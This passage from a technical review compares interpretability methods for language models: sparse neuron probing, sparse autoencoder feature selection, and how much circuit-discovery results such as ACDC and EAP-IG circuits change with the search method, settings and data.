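For larger k, Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding, which takes less compute and resembles backward elimination in batches. It fits a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest coefficients, refits, and repeats, keeping fewer each time. In Baker's version, which follows the published code, the number kept falls from 64 to 32, 16, 12, 10 and 8, then by one at a time. The penalty shifts from mostly ridge at the start, when many correlated neurons are present, to mostly lasso at the end.

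In the running example, a lightly penalised fit on all three features gives coefficients close to 1, 1 and 0, so adaptive thresholding drops x3 and returns the best pair. At k = 1, it has already dropped x3, so it fails as backward elimination does. Large weights that cancel each other can also make it keep the wrong features, although the ridge penalty reduces this risk.

The same search can choose different neurons if the examples in the dataset change. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for whether a name belongs to a politician. It may select a neuron that responds to anything political if the other examples are all names of people who aren't politicians, or one that responds to any person if they are random words. Similarly, if activations are averaged over a whole passage, a probe for French text can't distinguish a neuron for French in general from one for French nouns. No search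 can correct this, because the neuron it finds is the best predictor for the data it was given.

### Good predictors that the model doesn't use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, looked at the selected neurons as well as the accuracy of the probes. They studied two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R, and predicted grammatical attributes such as number and gender in nine languages. Each word's representation in M-BERT has 768 numbers, which they call neurons. They tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer with three rankings:

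- Linear trains a linear classifier and ranks neurons by the size of their weights.
- Gaussian adds neurons greedily, using a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations.
- Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between class averages, without training a classifier.

In all 156 cases for M-BERT, the three top-100 lists had more neurons in common than expected by chance. But chance would produce fewer than two shared neurons, so the lists could still differ greatly. Linear and Probeless usually agreed most. Probeless was also the most consistent across languages. For grammatical number, for example, its lists for Spanish and French shared 70 neurons out of 100, compared with 13 expected by chance.

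Researchers had usually judged a ranking by the accuracy of the classifier that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier, and added reversed and random rankings. In about half of the cases, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. Some of the Gaussian classifier's accuracy came from memorising which words had which label. When the same classifier was used throughout, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking was best for large ones. A greedy search avoids redundant neurons, which probably matters most in small sets.

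Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same kind of probe on every method's neurons, but their F1 scores still don't show whether the model uses those neurons. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by modifying the top neurons from each ranking and measuring the effect on the model's predictions for the attribute. Probeless did best on this test, although it did not excel at classification. An analyst who chose the ranking with the most accurate probe would therefore have picked less influential neurons. Probeless may have done best because it ranks neurons by the difference between class averages, which favours neurons with large activations, and changing a large activation tends to have a larger effect.

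### Exact search on dictionary features

Baker's November 2026 study applied exact search and adaptive thresholding to the features of a sparse autoencoder, then intervened on them. The model was the image generator SDXL-Turbo, and the autoencoder had 5,120 features. For each of 20 kinds of object, Baker generated images, marked the object's outline, and looked for features that distinguish patches inside the outline from those outside.

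Baker's own method, ESSI, ranks features by their share of the total activation on the target object minus their share on other objects. A binary search then finds the smallest k at which a probe on the top k features reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all features. Baker used the same 95% rule to choose k for adaptive thresholding and exact search. A fourth method, SAeUron, also ranks features but chooses how many to use by generating and scoring many images.

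The removal score averages the share of target-object images in which an image classifier no longer recognises the object after the edit and the share of other-object images that it still classifies correctly. A score of 0.5 can mean the edit did nothing. The insertion score is the change in the classifier's score for the added object, divided by the average change for the other objects. Baker set the strength of the edits either automatically with a probe or by trying several values and scoring the images.

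| Method | Removal, automatic strength | Removal, tuned strength | Insertion, automatic strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI (ranking) | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.994 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.481 |
| Exact search | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.860 |
| SAeUron (ranking) | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.592 |

At the automatic strength, adaptive thresholding and exact search had the same average removal score, but their results for individual objects were often very different. The next table gives five examples.

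| Object | Removal, adaptive | Removal, exact | Insertion, adaptive | Insertion, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.790 | 0.790 | 5.290 | 5.290 |
| Dogs | 0.999 | 0.624 | 5.389 | 0.987 |
| Horses | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.653 | 2.356 |
| Architecture | 0.609 | 0.918 | 5.784 | 2.888 |
| Birds | 0.510 | 0.539 | 3.267 | 1.029 |

For 12 of the 20 objects, including cats, the two methods had identical insertion scores at every strength, which suggests that they chose the same features. They must have chosen different features for the other eight, and neither method was consistently better on these. ESSI's scores matched those of exact search for only six objects. The selected features therefore depended on the method for at least eight of the 20 objects, which the equal average scores hid. Gurnee and colleagues' near-equal F1 scores could hide similar differences.

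Some of these differences may not come from the search. Exact search chose at most 8 features from 50 candidates, while adaptive thresholding started with 64 and could keep them all. The two also minimised different losses and could have different values of k under the 95% rule. Baker's comparison doesn't include forward stepwise selection or an ordinary lasso. A cleaner test would run greedy, lasso and exact searches on the same candidates, with the same loss and k, and then count the features they share.

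The amount of computation is a poor reason to avoid that test. Baker estimates 27.9 trillion arithmetic operations per object for exact search and 27.8 trillion for each of the other two methods. The totals are close because almost all the computation goes into producing the images and their activations. SAeUron, which had the best removal scores, needed about 9,000 times as many operations.

### Selection scores and the effects of interventions

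Exact search finds the set of features that best predicts a label, but Baker's results for dogs suggest that good predictors can be poor features to edit. Guo and colleagues explain in an October 2026 study why a better search can't solve this problem. Two models can give the same output for every recorded activation but respond differently when an analyst pushes the activations in a new direction. Any score based only on the recorded data is the same for both models, so it can't predict the effect of the push. This applies to correlations, mean differences and probe coefficients, and to a subset that a solver has proven optimal.

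Such pushes are common in practice. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 prompts per group in the evaluation data. The recorded activations in a group therefore varied in at most 10 directions, out of the thousands a model can have. Almost all of a typical edit lay outside those 10 directions.

Their alternative score, attribution, uses the model's gradient:

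attribution = average over prompts of (edit × gradient of the output)

This estimates the effect of a small edit and takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. For features that the researchers selected by the size of their probe coefficients, the coefficients typically overstated the effect of small edits by a factor of more than 100, partly because a coefficient also reflects whatever varies along with the feature.

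The choice of score also changed which features ranked highest. In each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues pushed the activations along each candidate feature's direction, by as much as the feature's highest recorded activation, and identified the candidate with the largest effect. Attribution ranked that candidate first in 16 combinations, the statistical importance score that had produced the candidates in 3, and the probe coefficient in 1.

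They then selected sets of up to ten features per task and switched them off on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, for every model and task. They also had a larger effect than sets chosen by the statistical importance score in three of the four models, but a smaller one in Gemma-2-2B. Attribution is designed to estimate this effect, so its advantage is unsurprising, and the researchers specified this comparison after seeing their main results. The attribution estimate also becomes unreliable for very strong edits. At five times a feature's highest recorded activation, it was off by more than half for most features.

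### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Lists of dictionary features can also vary because the candidate features come from a training run. Every analyst studying GPT-2 small chooses from the same neurons, but one who trains a new sparse autoencoder may find nothing like a given feature from an earlier one.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured how the amount of training data affects which features an autoencoder learns. It compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens (pieces of text) with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million. Within each comparison, the architecture, settings and number of training steps stayed the same. An algorithm paired each feature with at most one feature in the reference dictionary to maximise total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the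 decoder's. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

The smaller runs looked much better by other measures. At 25 million tokens, the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did. Probes using only the best single feature were also about as accurate at every size, and sometimes more accurate with less data. Checking only reconstruction or probe accuracy would not have revealed that most of the features lacked a close counterpart in the reference.

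More data should help only if there is one best dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a run on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as a run on all of it, if every optimal dictionary contains the same features and training comes close to an optimum. The first condition may well fail, because Paulo and Belrose, whom they cite, found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. A match of 29% should therefore be compared with the match between two full-size runs, which is probably well below 100%.

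Some of the disagreement may be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Lan and colleagues, who found that features from different autoencoders span similar spaces, and Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change with the seed carry little information for reconstruction or prediction. These seed-dependent features cluster in small subspaces that recur across runs, so different runs seem to describe the same subspace with different directions. A sparse probe is designed to select informative features, so the ones it selects may recur more often than the average feature. An analyst can check this by training a second autoencoder, repeating the selection, and matching the two short lists instead of the whole dictionaries.

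## Do the named circuits depend on the search?

The exact circuit searches described earlier handle networks of at most a few dozen components. In language models, researchers use heuristics to find circuits, and they can't compare the results with the smallest circuit because they don't know it. They can still compare heuristics with one another and check how much the circuits change with the data and settings.

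### Pruning edges and ranking edges

The common methods use pairs of prompts. In the indirect object identification task, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so the prompt no longer determines the answer. To test an edge, the analyst runs the model on the clean prompt but gives that edge the value it would have on the corrupted prompt.

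ACDC, the method by Conmy and colleagues, tests edges one at a time. If corrupting an edge changes the output by less than a threshold, the edge stays corrupted. This is the deletion search described earlier, applied to edges, so the result again depends on the testing order. If two parallel edges carry the same information, the search removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

The result also depends on the threshold and on the metric that measures the change in output. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried 11 thresholds, each about 2.5 times the next. Moving one step from their chosen threshold changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two or three. Small changes in output also add up. With a threshold of 0.00025 in one model, the finished circuit's output differed from the full model's by 0.29 on the same scale, over a thousand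 times the threshold.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once:

score = (change in the edge's value between the two prompts) × (gradient of the output metric)

The analyst averages each edge's score over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages. Measuring the effects exactly for GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs of the model, according to a formula from Méloux and colleagues. EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input, because the gradient at a single point can give a poor estimate of the effect of a large change.

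EAP is the ranking method from the section on greedy search, with estimated effects in place of correlations. Like that method, it ignores how the chosen parts work together. If a signal has to pass through three edges and one falls just below the cut-off, the other two are useless.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG on a copying task in Pythia models. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, then A B C, and has to produce D. Both methods kept the same number of edges. The last column is a rough calculation of the overlap between two random circuits of that size.

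| Model | Share of edges kept | Accuracy of ACDC circuits | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuits | Jaccard overlap | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 31% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160m | 12% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410m | 4% | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1b | 9% | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 3% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The choice of search strongly affects both which edges appear here and whether the circuit works. In the largest model, the two circuits share fewer than half of their edges, and only ACDC's can do the task. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach half of the full model's accuracy. ACDC has an advantage because it tests what remains after each removal, but its circuits aren't necessarily the smallest possible.

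### One task, 15,840 analyses

In August 2026, Mahale published the largest study of how circuits depend on the analyst's settings. It covers GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. He varied all eight choices described earlier except the graph's granularity. He took every setting from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan in advance. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. No circuit met the threshold rule in 8,279 of these, so 7,561 produced a result.

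Mahale then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems reach their decisions. A fixed program recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of analyses. The most common statement (41.1%) described a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) described a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers.

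The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 4%. This is low partly because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap above 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Based on Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, about 47% of pairs could not have exceeded 4%, whatever edges they contained.

Size also affects the statements. The next table gives the share of pairs that still differ when one factor is the same in both analyses.

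| Held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Corrupted inputs | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |

Random circuits of matching sizes differ in 42.3% of pairs, so the circuits do carry some information. But the 27.5% averages two very different groups. Circuits with 5,000 edges or more all gave the same statement, probably because circuits that large reach nearly every component and the statement is too coarse to distinguish them. A random circuit of 1,000 edges already touches all 156 components. At each size below 5,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs differed.

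The discovery objective is the closest thing to a choice of search in this study, and holding it constant barely reduces the disagreement. However, all the objectives score edges by gradients, so they are variants of one heuristic. The study includes neither exact search nor ACDC, so it can't show how much of the disagreement a better search would remove.

The table is also easy to misread. Fixing one choice leaves the six others free to vary, so a choice can matter a lot even if fixing it removes little disagreement. The figure for the seed, which determines which prompts are sampled, is therefore poor evidence that the sample doesn't matter. The mix of analyses affects the totals too. More than half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four metrics, because the threshold rule rejected almost none of that metric's circuits but 63–78% of those from the other three. Mahale has planned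 a replication on Pythia-160m, which would show whether the figures are specific to GPT-2 small.

### New samples and new wordings

Méloux and colleagues varied only the data. They ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples for each of three tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for reworded prompts. It is surprising that bootstrap samples gave the lowest overlap, because they share many of their examples, but differences in dataset size may explain it. The bootstrap circuits also reproduced the full model's behaviour poorly, with outputs that differed from the model's on 44% of inputs on average. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across bootstrap samples is above 0.8.

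Part of the trouble is that an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was about half the mean when they measured effects exactly, and often exceeded the mean when they estimated them with EAP. Averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of about 5% of the mean for exact effects and often 10% or more for EAP's estimates. Edges near the cut-off whose effects differ by a few per cent can therefore change rank from one sample of prompts to another, even with exact measurement.

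The search settings can affect the circuit more than the sample does. On a task where the model has to continue a date range with a later year, seven versions of EAP gave circuits of 10 to 33 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The most central of these circuits had 28 edges, and another had 17. Judging by the published overlap of 0.098, the two shared only 4 edges, yet both reproduced the full model's output on about 80% of inputs.

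*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the instability to EAP-IG's formula, which multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient. In its counterexample, the output is the sum of two edges' contributions, and the input moves from corrupted to clean in three steps.

| | Changes in value | Gradients | True effect | EAP-IG score |
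|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67 | 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 |
| Edge 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |

EAP-IG ranks edge 1 first although edge 2 has the larger effect. The value of edge 1 changes most in the middle step, where the change doesn't affect the output. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step and sums the products, which gives the true effect for both edges. They prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the edges' contributions add up, which is often not the case in a real network.

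Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used each sample to search for a circuit. Across samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. The results are plotted separately for each model and wording, with no overall average, so the improvement is hard to quantify. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful to the full model.

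Better scoring doesn't stop circuits from changing with the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found circuits separately for each prompt in GPT-2 small, on a subject-verb agreement task. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In a set of small models trained on code, the average overlap between patterns was 0.21 to 0.38 for one task and 0.32 to 0.45 for another, compared with about 0.03 by chance. Méloux and colleagues found a much higher figure, 0.799, for reworded prompts, perhaps partly because they averaged the scores over whole datasets, which hides differences between individual prompts.

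### Different edges, same computation?

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits all did the same thing. A model with two parallel routes for the same information has at least two valid circuits, and a search may return either.

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that this is what usually happens. They ran ACDC on the copying task with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and with a mixture of all four. Three samples for each of these five conditions, in each of five models, gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and circuits from different bands 0.366. But a circuit found on one sample had 99–102% of its original accuracy on another sample from the same band. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy on their own.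 Edges found in only one band helped on the other bands almost as much as on that band.

They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first symbol. The circuits for copying and recall had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one didn't help with the other. This is a useful control, but copying and recall required different answers, so a circuit for one was bound to do badly on the other. It doesn't show that the method would detect a difference between two mechanisms that produce the same answers.

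Mahale anticipated the objection and tested it. He recorded which prompts each circuit got right and measured agreement between circuits with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, so he concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

Kappa probably cannot support this conclusion, because it depends on which prompts the circuits get wrong, and two damaged copies of one mechanism can fail on different prompts for incidental reasons. For example, in the four larger models studied by Bayat Makou and colleagues, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, but circuits with the same average accuracies (88–96%) would agree on about 79–92% by chance. Their kappa would therefore also be close to zero, even though the circuits work almost equally well on one another's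 data.

Mahale's figure has two further weaknesses. A third of his circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits answered about 51% of prompts correctly, so many of them barely performed the task. He also doesn't say whether both circuits in a pair were tested on the same prompts. If the prompts changed with the seed, kappa for pairs with different seeds would be near zero whatever the circuits computed.

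A circuit can also perform well on other data without being a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the circuit for the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The addition-only circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the boxes-only circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit worked on both tasks because it contained parts of both mechanisms.

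Rai and colleagues also found that circuits can fail to transfer within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing things like the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and compared 136 pairs of circuits across three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other's variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. The median overlaps for these groups were 0.54, 0.55 and 0.45, so overlap is a weak predictor of whether one circuit can replace another.

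These results are compatible. When the wording is fixed, many of the differences between circuits seem to come from interchangeable edges, but changing the wording sometimes brings in different parts of the model. Mahale's circuits could differ for either reason, or because many of them are too small to work. Testing each working circuit on the others' prompts would be more informative than kappa.

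### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, adapt an idea close to stability selection so that it comes with a guarantee about changes to the dataset:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Run any circuit search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
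4. Keep a component if it almost certainly appears in more than a share τ of such runs, and exclude it if it is almost certainly absent from more than τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose someone swaps r of the examples for new ones, and apply the same random deletions to the old and new datasets. With probability pʳ the deletions remove all the swapped examples, and the search then sees identical data. A component's share of the runs can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as

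r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one swap could lower the share from 0.95 to 0.55 and two could lower it to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one swap.

Anani and colleagues prove that each certified component keeps its majority, which is a weaker result than the circuit that provably stays the same, as they describe it. A component whose share falls from 0.96 to 0.56 still has a majority but no longer passes the threshold of 0.95, so a new run would leave it out. A component that just missed the threshold could also enter the circuit.

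For GPT-2 small, the guarantees cover between 8 and 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. The larger guarantees use a deletion probability of 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average and none in about 37% of runs. Actual prompts can then make an edge appear in at most 63% of runs, but the thresholds were 85% or higher. The largest guarantees must therefore depend on how the program treats empty samples.

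The most striking stability figure, an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits from 40 random seeds, comes from an image classifier across 100 classes of photographs, not from a language model. The seed changed only the random deletions, and each circuit combined 1,000 of them. The figure is good evidence that 1,000 deletions are enough, but it doesn't measure how much the circuit would change with new photographs.

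The certified image circuits also had fewer components than the uncertified ones (34% against 70%) and higher accuracy (95% against 83%). The full model's accuracy was only 78%. However, each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. This accuracy measure therefore can't show whether a circuit recognises crocodiles or is merely biased towards that answer.

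A stable circuit need not be minimal in any of the senses defined earlier. If the underlying search always includes a redundant edge, that edge passes certification. Two interchangeable edges can each be selected in too few runs to be certified, as happens with near-duplicates in stability selection, and the circuit may no longer work with both missing. A stable circuit can also be wrong. If the two edges in Wu and colleagues' example behaved the same way on every prompt, EAP-IG would rank them wrongly in every run, and certification would not catch the mistake. As Wu and colleagues point out, a search could achieve perfect overlap by returning the same circuit for every task.
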